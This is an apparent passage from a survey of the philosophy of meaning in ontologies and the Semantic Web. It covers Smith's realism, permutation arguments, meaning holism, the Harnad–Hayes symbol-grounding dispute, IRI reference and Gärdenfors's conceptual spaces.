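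Smith uses a parody by the philosopher David Stove to answer the argument that, because we know things only as our minds grasp them, we know only our own concepts. In the parody, we can eat oysters only under the conditions that make eating possible, so we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves.

Smith's realism shaped how he defined the relations between terms. Ontologists usually read "A is_a B" as a statement that every instance of A is an instance of B. This reading allows "dog in Leipzig is_a dog" and "dog is_a dog or apple", which are true but of no scientific interest. Smith requires that A and B be universals and that, by scientific law, anything that is an A at a given time is also a B at that time. He also divides "part of" into several relations. For example, every human testis is part of a human being, though many human beings have none, whereas every woman has a heart as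 a part, though many hearts are not parts of women. A program that treats these relations as the same will produce false conclusions. The Semantic Network of the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies, contained links such as "Mental Process precedes Genetic Function" and "Fungus location_of Vitamin". It is hard to say what in the world would make these links true, and Smith blames the network builders' focus on concepts.

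Smith explains only briefly how a term comes to refer to its universal. He criticizes formal semantics for giving no "anchor" in reality, because the things in an interpretation may be mathematical abstractions. His own account is that terms in a computer can relate to real entities in the same way as terms printed in a scientific text. That is true, but it doesn't answer Harnad, who used the words in a book as his example of parasitic meaning. Printed terms refer because scientists use them in laboratories and train others to do the same. Smith takes this for granted, as a biologist reasonably might.

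Requiring terms to stand for universals could rule out some candidate meanings, since Smith notes that some things instantiate no universal, such as the combination of one politician's right knee and the pain in another's left leg. But the requirement would work much like Lewis's preference for natural classes, and would leave the same doubt about whether "cat" stands for cats or for dogs. An axiom stating the requirement would only be more theory, as Putnam said of causation, so the requirement would have to hold independently of the ontology. Smith does not explain how it could.

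Ginsberg (2008), in *Ontological Indeterminacy and the Semantic Web*, argues that incompatible conceptual systems can fit the same subject equally well, in both science and everyday life, so an ontology's definitions do not establish what its terms refer to. Smith accepts that science describes the world at several levels, so that a biologist may speak of cells and a chemist of molecules, but those descriptions are compatible. When two systems are incompatible, a realist has to say which one's terms match the universals, and if both fit equally well, the evidence does not favour either.

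### Chairs and chair functions

In 2024, Barton and colleagues used an ontology with four terms to show that even complete definitions can achieve little. A function "inheres in" the thing that has it. For example, the function of being sat on inheres in a chair.

| Term | Label | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| F_002 | chair | something in which an F_003 inheres |
| F_003 | chair function | an F_004 that inheres in an F_002 |
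| F_004 | function | none (primitive) |
| R_005 | inheres in | none (primitive) |

F_002 and F_003 each have a necessary and sufficient condition, which is the most a definition can supply, but each condition uses the other term. Even if everyone agrees on what "function" and "inheres in" mean, F_002 and F_003 can stand for tables and table functions, or for doors and door functions.

The extent of the failure can be calculated for a small room that contains a chair, a table and a door, each with one function, which makes six things. F_002 and F_003 could each stand for any of the 64 sets of these things, which gives 4,096 combinations. The definitions are true in eight of them, because F_002 can stand for any selection of the three objects, including all or none, as long as F_003 stands for the matching functions. The definitions therefore rule out 99.8 per cent of the combinations but still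 do not distinguish a chair from a door.

Barton and colleagues also mention cases, studied by Garbacz, in which an ontology treats two terms in exactly the same way. An anatomical ontology might state that left hands and right hands are hands, that no hand is both, and that a typical person has one of each. We can then swap the referents of "left hand" and "right hand" while every other term keeps its own. A permutation normally has to change the referents of many terms, which people might notice as soon as they applied the other words. This swap changes only two, yet the difference between them matters in surgery. To break the symmetry, an author has to notice it and add something true of only one of the terms.

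Ontologists usually address this problem with natural language. In the chair ontology, the English definitions are as circular as the formal ones, but nobody who reads the label "chair" will suppose that F_002 includes doors. Neuhaus gives a set of examples with only one axiom, that no P is an R, which is about nothing as it stands. If we write "Dog" for P and "GermanShepherd" for R, it becomes a false claim about dogs. With "Biology" and "Chemistry" it becomes a claim about sciences, and with "Biolgy" and "Chenistry" we assume the same claim with spelling mistakes. A reasoner treats all four versions alike. It would not detect a conflict even if the author of the axiom about dogs added the comment that the German shepherd is a popular breed of dog.

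Neuhaus therefore defines an ontology as a document whose vocabulary, annotations and axioms together enable a competent user to work out the intended interpretation. An annotation here is anything that documents the terms, such as a label, a comment or a picture. This definition describes actual practice better than Guarino's because it counts the Gene Ontology's English definitions as part of the ontology. It also makes the ontology's meaning depend on a reader. Neuhaus remarks that English annotations are of limited use to someone who does not know English. A reasoner cannot understand annotations in any natural language.

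Barton and colleagues consider the remedy only partial. Anyone who accepts Quine's argument about "gavagai" will think that English is indeterminate in the same way, and will expect an ontology to inherit this indeterminacy from its labels. Additional statements, formal or informal, can reduce the uncertainty, but no number of them can guarantee that two users refer to the same things.

### What changes when an ontology grows

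Ontologies also have to keep the meanings of their terms stable while people add to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) uses "holism" for views on which the meanings of all the words in a language are interdependent. If the strongest form of holism is true of ontologies, changing one term changes the meanings of all the others. Many medical ontologies reuse the term "disease" from a shared general ontology, so a specialist who added a new infection to one of them would then change what "disease" means in all the rest.

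How bad this is depends on which statements make up a term's meaning. Barton and colleagues suggest that authors should tag each axiom as analytic, meaning true purely because of what its terms mean, or synthetic, meaning that its truth also depends on the facts. In Quine's example of hearts and kidneys, an author might define a class as the vertebrates with hearts, and record as a discovery that its members are the vertebrates with kidneys. Someone who finds a vertebrate with a kidney may guess that it belongs to the class, but membership depends by definition on having a heart.

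The tags would matter if scientists made a surprising discovery. Putnam imagined discovering that cats are robots controlled from Mars. Suppose an ontology defines C_001, labelled "cat", as the kind of animal that meows. Barton and colleagues would keep the definition and conclude that C_001 has no instances on Earth. A new term, C_002, could then stand for the kind of robot that meows and take over the label "cat". A causal theorist would say that the English word "cat" had referred to the robots all along. Both can be right, because the code's reference depends on its definition, while the word's depends on how people use it. As a result, a label and the term it belongs to can come to refer to different things.

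The simplest proposal is that a term's meaning is its definition. Adding unrelated terms to the ontology then leaves that meaning unchanged, but many terms have no formal definition and so would have no formal meaning. A broader proposal counts every necessary condition and every sufficient condition that follows from the analytic axioms. Barton and colleagues prefer a third proposal, which keeps only the necessary conditions and leaves out trivial ones such as "every squirrel is a squirrel or a koala". Readers who, like Quine, reject the analytic-synthetic distinction can collect the same kind of conditions from all the axioms. Barton and colleagues call the result an inferential role instead of a meaning.

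The difference shows up if we start with "every squirrel is an animal" and add one more analytic axiom.

| Axiom added | Does "squirrel" change, counting necessary and sufficient conditions? | Counting only necessary conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Every koala is an animal | no | no |
| Every black squirrel is a squirrel | yes | no |
| No squirrel is a building | yes | yes |
| Every animal is an organism | yes | yes |

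Counting only necessary conditions is preferred because of the difference shown in the second row. On the broader proposal, every new subclass changes the meaning of the classes above it, since a new kind of squirrel, for example, supplies a sufficient condition for being a squirrel. If only necessary conditions count, a specialist can add a new kind of infection without changing the meaning of "disease".

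Both proposals need a good account of what is trivial. Even the axiom about koalas adds a sufficient condition for being a squirrel, since it entails that every koala which is not an animal is a squirrel. There are no such koalas, so the statement cannot be false. The preferred proposal excludes statements that are equivalent to a tautology given everything the ontology entails. Taken literally, this would exclude every consequence of the axioms, because the axioms make all their consequences equivalent to one another and to any tautology. A shorter version, *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies (Extended Abstract)* (2025), instead refers to "a process of tautology elimination". That seems to be the right idea, but the process still needs to be specified.

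Even under the narrower proposal, the meanings of terms still depend on one another in many ways. Adding "No squirrel is a building" changes the meaning of "building" as well as "squirrel". A term's meaning can also change indirectly. If every pet is a cat or a dog, and somebody adds that cats and dogs are mammals, then being a mammal becomes a necessary condition for being a pet, although nobody edited "pet". Barton and colleagues advise people not to change the necessary conditions of terms that someone else created or that they have already published themselves. They recommend introducing a new term or asking the original author to make the change.

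This advice is useful for maintaining an ontology, but it doesn't settle what the terms refer to. Each proposal treats a term's meaning as a collection of statements, and all of those statements would remain true if the terms' referents were permuted. Under any of these proposals, "disease" could keep the same meaning for twenty years while two hospitals applied it to different patients.

### Do ontologies need to capture meaning?

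Declerck (2014), in *Why naïve semantics cannot be formalized*, considers the complaint that formal languages are too rigid for everyday concepts. He replies that it is mostly ill-founded, and irrelevant in any case, because it assumes that an ontology is meant to be a faithful model, either of how people conceive the world (Guarino) or of the world itself (Smith). Declerck thinks that ontologies exist to help people categorise things, find information and handle data, and to standardise how they do so. On this view, which he calls instrumentalism, we should judge ontologies by whether they work.

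The Gene Ontology supports Declerck's reply. A search for kinases finds the right proteins even though no program knows what a kinase is, and a better theory of reference would not improve the results. His reply is also a fair answer to anyone who infers from the permutation proof that ontologies are useless.

It still depends on reference, though. The search works because curators attached "kinase activity" to proteins that transfer phosphate groups. If half of them had used the term for something else, every inference would still be valid, but the results would be wrong. An instrumentalist can accept this and say that training and checking curators is part of what makes an ontology work. What the terms refer to then becomes a question about the people who apply them.

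*Ontology Development is Consensus Creation, Not (Merely) Representation* (Neuhaus and Hastings, 2022) holds that the primary task of an ontology is to establish a vocabulary in which people can express what they know, and that recording facts is secondary. Experts who disagree about a term have to negotiate, so ontologists need social skills that most technical courses do not teach. These experts already share a natural language in which they can discuss examples, so they do not have to build up the meaning of a term like "kinase" from axioms.

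*The illusionary goal of automating ontology development* extends this to software. The paper distinguishes agreement among the experts who build an ontology from agreement in the wider community that will use it. Because both require people to take part, it concludes that no program can carry out the whole process, with or without language models. If we want the community's consent, this conclusion follows no matter what machines can do. But it does not rule out having a program write the axioms and definitions for people to accept or reject.

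People who accept the same definition may still apply it differently. In an example from Barton and colleagues, John and Mary could approve the same entry for "table" and the same axioms about tables. They might discover only when they list the furniture that John counts the nightstand as a table and Mary does not.

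## 2001 to 2008: the dispute over whether the Semantic Web has a semantics

John and Mary can discuss whether the nightstand is a table. The designers of the Semantic Web wanted to connect programs whose authors had never met, so they needed names that programs could interpret without such a discussion.

### What the project promised

In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, described the Semantic Web in *Scientific American* with James Hendler and Ora Lassila. The computational linguist Yorick Wilks (2008), in *The Semantic Web*, recalls their example of software that books a doctor's appointment for an elderly relative. The software has to check the doctor's and the relative's diaries, which are in separate databases, to find a time that suits both.

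The ordinary web already had pages about doctors, but people had to read them. Parsia and Patel-Schneider wrote in *Meaning and the Semantic Web* that the main philosophical difference between the two webs was that the Semantic Web was supposed to provide "machine accessible meaning", based largely on the meaning of names. These names were IRIs, which most writers at the time called URIs.

The formal semantics that W3C published for RDF in 2004 provided much less than this. It treats an IRI as a plain name and assumes no connection between what the IRI denotes and any document that a browser retrieves with it. If the IRI for Felix leads to a page with his photograph, the formal semantics ignores the photograph. It also assumes that an IRI means the same thing wherever and whenever it occurs, and leaves changes in meaning over time to future research.

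### Harnad proposes another name

In September 2002 Harnad read the abstract of "Where are the Semantics on the Semantic Web?", which set a "gold standard" under which two software agents that had never interacted could successfully exchange information. In a message headed "The Syntactic Web", Harnad (2002) replied that this was coordinated use of symbols, which might be very useful but was not semantics, because semantics also requires the objects the symbols refer to and some means of connecting the symbols to them. He mentioned conscious meaning as a third requirement but thought it best to ignore it.

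He defined syntax as the manipulation of symbols by their shapes alone. Since the Semantic Web's programs did nothing else, he asked why people did not give syntax the credit. He had a similar complaint about the word "ontology". Philosophers use it to mean what exists, which would include actual chairs and storms, whereas computer scientists use it to mean a set of symbols that refer to such things.

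Hendler (2002) answered the same day that symbol grounding "in web space" was doable. He thought the Semantic Web was based on such grounding in almost every respect, though many in the field had not yet realised this. He referred Harnad to Berners-Lee's notes on how identifiers could anchor meaning, and added that he was busy building the Semantic Web and worried less about the philosophy than some people would like.

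Harnad replied, "That's grounding symbols in symbols, not symbols in their meanings!" He said he admired the work and saw the dispute as being about the meaning of the word "semantic". He would also have accepted the name "Semantically Interpretable Web".

Whether Hendler was right depends on what an identifier is supposed to anchor meaning to. If a program follows the IRI for Felix to a document which states that Felix is a cat, it gains another statement, like Harnad's learner looking up a Chinese word in a Chinese dictionary. When someone on a W3C mailing list doubted that a string could get its meaning by leading software to another string, Carroll (2007) replied that there was "Long established prior art - a dictionary." His answer works for people who can already read the definitions, but Harnad's problem concerns a system that cannot.

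### Who decides what an identifier denotes

The people building the Semantic Web disagreed about where the meaning of an IRI comes from. Berners-Lee held that the IRI's owner decides what it means. Most IRIs begin with a domain name, and the domain's registered owner can delegate parts of it to other people. Under this view, an owner should publish documents at the IRI that more or less define it.

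Parsia and Patel-Schneider report that a January 2003 draft of the RDF standard included a section on the authoritative definition of terms. Critics objected, mostly because the section left no room for people to differ about what a name meant, and the 2004 version omitted it.

The two researchers proposed that the meaning of a name should depend on the document that contains it and any documents it explicitly imports. An author could then ignore the usual meaning of "invoice" and use one in which the seller owes the buyer money. They thought this much anarchy was necessary to prevent "totalitarianism". Companies trading with each other could still agree to import the same documents.

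According to *Summary of IRW Workshop*, Patel-Schneider discussed an IRI at a 2006 workshop that was in the White House's domain, ended in "president", and was meant to denote George W. Bush. He argued that a reasoner should not have to accept that the IRI denotes Bush unless its data import the White House's statement saying so.

This proposal settles which statements a program has to accept, but not what the names in those statements refer to. Two programs that import the same document share its axioms, but the authors in the blocks example shared all their axioms about "on" and still used the word for different relations. Parsia and Patel-Schneider acknowledged part of this difficulty when they wrote that consensus requires the same background theory and also the "same external intuitions", which lie outside the Semantic Web.

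At the same workshop, Hayes said that the Semantic Web languages would work "exactly unchanged" if their identifiers were not URIs and the web did not exist. This worried the chair, Henry Thompson. Thompson (2006) argued that if Hayes was right, the project did not differ in any interesting way from the previous 35 years of work on knowledge representation, which had made "dismally slow" progress. Supporters therefore had a practical reason to hope that web identifiers contributed something to meaning.

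In June 2007 the argument resumed on a W3C mailing list, after Berners-Lee ruled that one URI could not identify both a document and a person. John Black, another participant, objected that denoting is something people do with symbols. He called it "more like a dance", in which speaker and hearer keep adjusting to each other, and thought no standards body could establish it by decree.

Berners-Lee answered that the Semantic Web was an engineered system, designed to differ from natural language in this respect. He noted that committees had successfully standardised pipe threads and the distance between rails. W3C owned an IRI for him and had given him the right to say what it stood for, so he argued that using it for something else would be an error.

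Hayes (2007) accepted that IRIs have owners, but asked how an owner could tell anyone what an IRI stands for: "How does one publish an intention?" Berners-Lee's IRI contained his name, so English speakers who knew the web could guess what it stood for. But an owner who wanted an IRI to denote Venus, or a pet cat, could only describe the thing, and no finite ontology can single out one referent. Hayes agreed that a huge effort had fixed the meanings of OWL's own vocabulary about as well as anyone could, but that effort did not extend to the terms people define in OWL.

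The comparison with pipes also has a weakness. A plumber discovers that two pipes have different threads when trying to join them, but programs can exchange data for years without any sign that their databases use the same IRI for different cats.

### The planet Venus

The next day Hayes asked what ties the IRI for "astronomical body" to astronomical bodies in an ontology which asserts that Venus is one. Because Herbrand's models are made of symbols, he thought that only using the names outside the formalism could tie them to things. He suggested that an IRI's owner could use it in an English sentence, if we assume that English words are grounded. The owner could also connect an IRI for a person to something that people already accept as identifying that person, such as a social security number or a photograph of their face. Hayes had done all three for himself on a web page.

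Tammet was not convinced that such a page could guarantee that its IRI would always denote the actual Pat Hayes. Other people would make up their own IRIs for him, and someone would then have to state that two of them were equal. Such a statement is true only if both IRIs stand for the man, since the strings differ and the pages they lead to probably differ too. (Researchers have since measured how reliably people use identity links like this.)

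Another participant, Davis (2007), asked how Hayes would attach the English word "Venus" to the planet. Black replied that, in general, nobody does. People who write "Venus" expect their readers to have had similar experiences, such as an adult pointing at a bright light in the sky and saying the word. Speakers can also correct misunderstandings. If one says that Venus is wonderful and the other praises her backhand, the first can explain that they meant the planet, not the tennis player. Hayes (2007) wrote that he entirely agreed and wished he had put it so clearly.

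Black added that people can sometimes attach a name to its referent physically, as they do with a bar code on a parcel. Everyone who handles the parcel then encounters the symbol and the thing together. This method does not work for referents such as planets.

Davis saw no difference between the word "Venus" and an IRI for Venus, since neither can be attached to the planet. He suggested that two people share a meaning when the networks of relations among their symbols have the same structure, because the thing at the center of both networks must then be the same. But the permutation argument shows that two networks can have the same structure while their symbols stand for different things.

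Davis's second argument is better. He imagined a stranger who can communicate with you only by arranging coloured pebbles. Crimson pebbles always sit between two others, so you suspect that crimson represents some relation, but you cannot tell which. Then you find you can turn the pebbles over. A yellow one has a picture of the young Elvis Presley on its back, and a white one has a picture of him when older. Crimson pebbles link both of these to a blue pebble with nothing on its back. You might guess that crimson means "picture" and that blue stands for Elvis. Davis compared turning a pebble over to looking up an IRI on the web.

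This works for somebody who recognises Elvis. A program that looks up the IRI receives an image file, which is just another string of symbols unless the program can recognise what is in the picture. Davis assigned that step to people, which brings his position close to that of Hayes, who also relied on people to connect the names with things outside the data.

### Access, reference and baptism

*In Defense of Ambiguity* (Hayes and Halpin, 2008) attributes much of the confusion to the word "identify", which Web engineers used for both access and reference. A name accesses a thing if it provides a causal path to it, as a web address does to a page, and refers to a thing if someone uses it to mention that thing. Access requires a network and some energy, but no understanding. Only users of a language can refer to things, but they don't need a physical connection to them at the time. Someone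 in Boston can talk about the Eiffel Tower without any signal passing between them and Paris.

The web's architecture determines what an IRI accesses, but people decide what it refers to. They can use a bookseller's web address to refer to the company instead of its home page. Most things people talk about can't be accessed through the web. It can reach files, mailboxes and even a Coke machine in Australia, but not the weather in Oaxaca or anything in the past.

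W3C's architecture group had tried to mark the difference by how a server responds. If the server returns a page directly, the IRI stands for an "information resource", roughly something a message can convey. If the server replies "303 See Other" and redirects the program to another address, the IRI could stand for anything. Hayes and Halpin compared this to making a postman dance a jig when delivering an official letter. The method also fails, because "anything" includes web pages, so a program still cannot determine whether the original IRI stands for the Eiffel Tower or for another page about it.

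Hayes and Halpin preferred an explicit RDF statement that a given page describes whatever a given IRI refers to. Owners could then explain how they would like others to use an IRI, though Hayes and Halpin accepted that the web's architecture could not force anyone to comply.

Berners-Lee's side could appeal to the causal theory of names developed by the American philosopher Saul Kripke. In this theory, a name gets its referent in a "baptism", when somebody encounters a thing and names it. Later speakers learn the name from earlier ones and intend to use it for the same thing. The name keeps its referent whatever descriptions people associate with it, so "Gustave Eiffel" would still refer to the same man if he had never built the tower.

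On the web, registering a domain name would serve as the baptism. The owner would decide what each IRI refers to and publish documents to communicate this. Anyone in doubt could look up the owner and telephone them.

Hayes and Halpin gave several reasons why this does not work. Registering a domain does not bring its owner into contact with Gustave Eiffel, who died long ago, so the owner has to describe him. The owner cannot convey the referent directly to other people, and further descriptions leave room for doubt. Names also pass from one speaker to the next through communication, which can go wrong. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that Africans may have used "Madagascar" for part of the mainland, and that Marco Polo misunderstood them and applied it to the island.

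These objections vary in strength. Because owners can only describe what they mean, other people may not know what an IRI refers to. But Kripke's theory concerns what makes a name refer, and it lets us use a name for something we could not identify, as Neuhaus does with "birch". Someone who copies an IRI, intending to use it as its owner does, might therefore refer to the owner's cat even though no description has singled out the cat. Kripke also allowed people to introduce a name by description, as a detective might introduce "Jack the Ripper".

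The greater difficulty is that each step in Kripke's chain requires someone who intends to preserve the reference. A program that copies an IRI from one file to another has no such intention, so it has to come from the people who wrote the program or use it. So even if Kripke's theory applies to IRIs, their meaning is parasitic in Harnad's sense.

### How distinctions can add ambiguity

Hayes and Halpin also claimed that saying more about a thing can make reference to it more ambiguous. They describe two intelligent adults who discovered that they disagreed about whether a fitted carpet was "in" an office or "part of" it. After more than an hour of examples, it emerged that one thought of an office roughly as a place for people to occupy, and the other as the volume of space inside its walls. Both had used the word "office" successfully for years because the difference had never mattered.

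The same problem arises with people. Some ontologies treat a person as a thing that exists as a whole at each moment and stays the same thing over time. Others treat a person as a history extended in time, with the child and the adult as different parts. A program that mixes the two conceptions can infer that Berners-Lee is both 7 and 52 years old, because it assigns the child's age and the adult's age to the same thing. An ontology that records only people's friends and mailboxes doesn't need to specify which conception it uses.

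This is compatible with Hayes's statement, in the 2004 semantics, that a larger set of assertions has fewer interpretations, although the two seem to conflict. If the vocabulary and the domain stay fixed, an additional axiom can eliminate interpretations but not add any. But new vocabulary often introduces new things into the domain. Once an ontology includes both a continuing person and that person's history, "Tim Berners-Lee" has two possible referents instead of one. Further axioms can rule one out, but keeping an IRI unambiguous forever would require axioms that settle every distinction anyone might draw later.

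Hayes and Halpin therefore recommended accepting ambiguity. A name that refers to both a person and the person's website seldom misleads people, because a statement about a salary, for example, can only apply to the person.

### Valid inferences from mixed-up names

Anne Cregan, who began a doctorate on the subject in 2003, took such confusions more seriously. In *Symbol Grounding for the Semantic Web* (2007), she described ontologies as intricate "castles in the air" because nothing systematically links their logical structures to the things they represent. McDermott had used almost the same phrase in 1978 about KRL, which lacked a formal semantics, whereas Cregan applied it to ontologies written in languages that had one.

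People can link two ontologies by deciding which of their terms correspond. But Cregan pointed out that the Semantic Web was supposed to let systems exchange data without anyone matching them up in advance. She thought this required a way to settle differences of meaning without human mediation or rules of thumb. Otherwise, a mismatch between a symbol and its referent could lead to inferences that were logically valid but meaningless.

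A case of this kind came up in Valentina Presutti's talk at the 2006 workshop. Suppose one site uses an IRI for the researcher Aldo Gangemi and records that he is male, while another uses the same IRI for his home page and records that the page is badly formed HTML. A program that combines their data can validly infer that something is both male and badly formed HTML.

An axiom can expose this mistake. If an ontology states that no person is a web page, a reasoner will report a contradiction. Hayes and Halpin describe such a case, in which somebody states that the address of a colleague's home page "lives in Kansas". But the axiom does not help when the two referents are of the same kind, as when one site uses the IRI "Tower" for the Eiffel Tower in France and another for the copy in Paris, Texas.

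| Statement | "Tower" is the one in France | "Tower" is the one in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Site A: Gustave Eiffel built Tower | true | false |
| Site B: Tower is in Texas | false | true |
| Conclusion: Gustave Eiffel built something that is in Texas | false | false |

Each site's statement is true under its own interpretation, and the conclusion follows validly from the two statements. The conclusion is still false, because a valid inference preserves truth only within a single interpretation, and neither intended interpretation makes both statements true. Under RDF's semantics, a program cannot give "Tower" one referent in site A's data and another in site B's. In the current draft, W3C states that even extensions of RDF cannot interpret different occurrences of one IRI differently.

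Cregan called for strategies to ground the terms. Cregan (2005) had already suggested that people share a common semantic ground and extend their concepts from it by processes such as abstraction and categorisation. She also argued there that defining a term marks out a territory in a conceptual landscape, and that we can define terms by example, semantic relation, analysis or rule. Examples look the most promising for grounding, because one can show somebody the tower. Semantic relations and analysis mostly connect a term to other terms, as ontologies already do.

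Hayes (2008) agreed that nobody could get grounding "by making purely formal assertions", but he doubted that the Semantic Web needed a special mechanism for it. In his experience, people grounded their referents "well enough in practice" without instructions, and he thought any universal advice would be wrong. He added, "Ontologies have the same entailments whether or not the terms are grounded."

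That is correct, and it also explains how the mistake about the tower can go unnoticed. Hayes's claim that people manage well enough is about how often such mistakes happen, which we cannot infer from his theorem.

### Public use, natural language and shared inference

Hayes and Halpin's own account of meaning started from sentences rather than names. They thought the meaning of "Dan Connolly" comes from how a community uses all the sentences that mention him. Someone who hears that Dan Connolly works for W3C can infer that this is not the football player. They thought we should interpret an unfamiliar IRI in the same way, by looking at how people use it, assuming that those people are mostly right, and finding the interpretation that makes sense of what they write. They took this method from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that disagreement is intelligible only against a background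 of massive agreement.

Halpin later treated the Semantic Web as another public language, following Wittgenstein. He proposed using people's everyday web searches as evidence of what IRIs mean to them. Legg (2007), in *Peirce, meaning and the semantic web*, drew a similar view from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, on which a sign's meaning is the way people interpret it and use it to produce further signs. Legg argued that the pages of such a highly connected web already contain plenty of evidence about meaning.

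How far this answers Harnad depends on what counts as use. If use includes only the statements that contain an IRI, a permutation can reinterpret all of them at once. Hayes and Halpin also included the behaviour that sentences lead to. When someone buys a ticket to the Eiffel Tower and arrives in France, that helps to distinguish the tower from the copy in Texas, but it relies on people's behaviour rather than the software's.

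Wilks argued that formal languages depend on natural language for their meaning. He rejected the assumption, held by researchers since the early days of AI, that their predicates only looked like English words and were really formal objects free from ambiguity and change. Predicates in Cyc had come to mean something different from what coders meant by them twenty years earlier. Natural language changes in the same way, as when we "dial" a number on a phone that has no dial.

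A permanent IRI does not guarantee a permanent referent, even for scientific terms. FlyBase, a database on fruit-fly genetics, ties each gene's identifier to a stretch of DNA, but researchers revise these stretches as they discover more about what controls the gene. What the gene name "rutabaga" referred to had changed significantly several times in a decade, while biologists went on using the name. Wilks took this to refute Putnam's view that scientists can fix what a word refers to for everyone else. That may be too strong, since one could instead say that biologists had the same gene in mind throughout and were correcting its boundaries.

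Wilks proposed deriving the formal data from ordinary text with software that extracts names and facts. The terms would then inherit meaning from the way people use the words. He cited early evidence that the web might hold enough text to show this use in detail. A collection of 1.5 billion words contained 67 per cent of the three-word sequences in a random passage of 1,000 words, or 74 per cent if the sequences could skip up to four words. By extrapolation, complete coverage would require about 750 billion words.

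Even complete coverage would only record how words occur together. It could keep an ontology's terms closer to current English than a programmer's memory does, but Harnad would object that the text is still only symbols. He could accept Wilks's claim that an ontology's terms depend on language and add that language depends on speakers who can recognise the things they talk about.

In 2010 Hitzler and van Harmelen, in *A Reasonable Semantic Web*, proposed a definition that avoids reference altogether. They treat semantics as shared inference. If one program tells another that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands, the two understand each other to the extent that they draw the same further conclusions. An ontology can require some conclusions and forbid others:

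- RDF Schema can state that whatever is the capital of something is a city. The receiving program then has to conclude that Amsterdam is a city.
- OWL can add that a country has only one capital and that Amsterdam and The Hague are different. The receiving program may then not conclude that The Hague is also the capital.

As the ontology grows, it requires and forbids more conclusions, so the programs can differ less. Hitzler and van Harmelen add that programs need not get every inference right, because web data are too large and messy. They would measure a reasoner as people measure a search engine, by how many of its answers are correct and how many of the correct answers it finds.

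This gives engineers something they can test, and it measures exactly what Harnad in 2002 had called coordinated use of symbols. By this measure, the two authors' programs in the blocks example would count as understanding each other perfectly.

### Facts or a word?

Harnad thought the disagreement was only about the word "semantic", and he was right as far as he and Hayes were concerned. Both accepted that the programs match the shapes of symbols, that formal statements cannot connect a name to its referent, and that inference works the same without that connection. Hayes used "semantics" as logicians do, for a theory of when statements are true, while Harnad reserved it for the connection between a name and its referent. W3C comes close to granting Harnad's point by leaving social conventions out of its formal semantics.

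Harnad also disagreed with Hendler and Berners-Lee about facts. Hendler's claim that grounding is possible in web space is true for some names. A document can state its own IRI, which Hayes and Halpin compare to wearing a name badge, and a program can use the IRI to retrieve the document without anyone interpreting anything. Harnad's reply that this grounds symbols in symbols is accurate, but here the name refers to symbols. Hendler's claim fails for planets and cats, because the web can retrieve only descriptions and pictures of them.

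Berners-Lee's rule can settle who decides what an IRI denotes, but it does not give a program a way to find the referent. In the 2001 example, the relative's diary and the doctor's might use the same IRI for different branches of a clinic. The software could then find a time that suits both the relative and the doctor but send the patient to the wrong building.

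## 2004: Gärdenfors proposes geometry in place of axioms

The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors thought that similarity is central to meaning, and that the Semantic Web had left it out. If the dermatologist had no free time that week, and the software had to choose between an allergist and a dermatologist in the next town, it would need some measure of how close each alternative comes to what the patient wanted. Agreement on which branch of the clinic an IRI stands for would get the patient to the right building, but it would not provide that measure.

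### The argument against axioms

Gärdenfors (2004), in *How to make the Semantic Web more semantic*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Ontology languages express relations between classes, such as that every cat is an animal, and let programs draw inferences from them.
2. People know much more than this about what words mean. In particular, they know which things are alike, for instance that orange is closer to yellow than to blue.
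3. We can represent similarity as distance in a space. The same space also shows which classes include or exclude each other, so most taxonomies could be reconstructed from the geometry.
4. Programs that used such spaces would have little need for hand-written class axioms, and symbolic inference engines would be largely superfluous.

In *The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview*, the writer Clay Shirky (2003) had already complained that the Semantic Web offered little, calling it "a machine for creating syllogisms", which are inferences like the one from "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal". This is not literally true, because a reasoner can also make inferences that are not syllogisms. For example, from the OWL axiom that a country has only one capital, it can infer that two names for the Dutch capital refer to the same city.

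When Raubal and Adams took up Gärdenfors's case in *The Semantic Web Needs More Cognition*, two reviewers made the same objection. Aldo Gangemi thought the claim about syllogisms was outdated and "probably wrong even in 2004". Philipp Cimiano pointed out that combining concepts is the core of OWL, but agreed that Semantic Web languages do not handle similarity well. So the gap in step 2 is real, even though Gärdenfors understated what the languages could do.

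Gärdenfors's criticism of the Semantic Web grew out of his older objections to model theory. For a logician, the meaning of "red" in a given situation is a set of things, and any set can serve as a meaning. A chart of 330 colour samples has 2³³⁰ possible sets of samples, or about 10⁹⁹, and nearly all of them are random scatterings that no language has a word for. In his 2014 slides, *Conceptual Spaces as a Basis for Semantic Modelling*, Gärdenfors called this "ontologically promiscuous". He also complained that model theory cannot explain how people learn concepts, and that nothing suggests the brain represents possible worlds or functions of functions. His example was Lewis's definition of the meaning of an adverb, which uses the word "function" or "functions" seven times.

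The complaint about brains matters only if a theory of meaning is supposed to describe them. Linguists who use model theory do not usually expect this, but Gärdenfors did. He had written in 1995 that meanings are mental, and that truth comes in only afterwards, when we compare what is in the mind with the world. At the same 2004 conference as Gärdenfors, Smith placed the meaning of scientific terms in the world instead.

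### Dimensions, regions and prototypes

In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, Gärdenfors (2004) proposes using geometry instead of axioms. A quality dimension is a respect in which things can be more or less alike, such as temperature, weight or pitch. Each dimension has a shape. Weight is a line that starts at zero, whereas hue is a circle on which red lies between orange and purple. Some dimensions belong together in a domain. The colour domain, for example, consists of hue, brightness and saturation (how far the colour is from grey).

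A conceptual space combines one or more domains, and each particular thing is a point in the space, with a coordinate on each dimension. *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) gives a mathematical version, in which a conceptual space is a set whose points can be mixed in any proportions, and a concept is a convex subset. A subset C is convex if, for any two points x and y in C, every mixture t·x + (1 − t)·y with t between 0 and 1 is also in C. For example, every shade between two shades of red is also red.

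In his slides, Gärdenfors distinguishes properties from concepts. A property such as "red" is a convex region in one domain, and adjectives usually stand for properties. Nouns usually stand for concepts, which need regions in several domains. The concept of an apple would include regions for colour, shape and taste, a weight for each domain's importance, and correlations between domains, such as the tendency of redder apples to be sweeter.

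Gärdenfors based his account of the regions' boundaries on the work of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. They judge robins, for example, to be more typical birds than penguins. The most typical point in a region is its prototype. The prototype for birds need not be an actual bird, or even a complete description of one, since it has a certain shape but no particular age. A new thing goes into the category with the nearest prototype.

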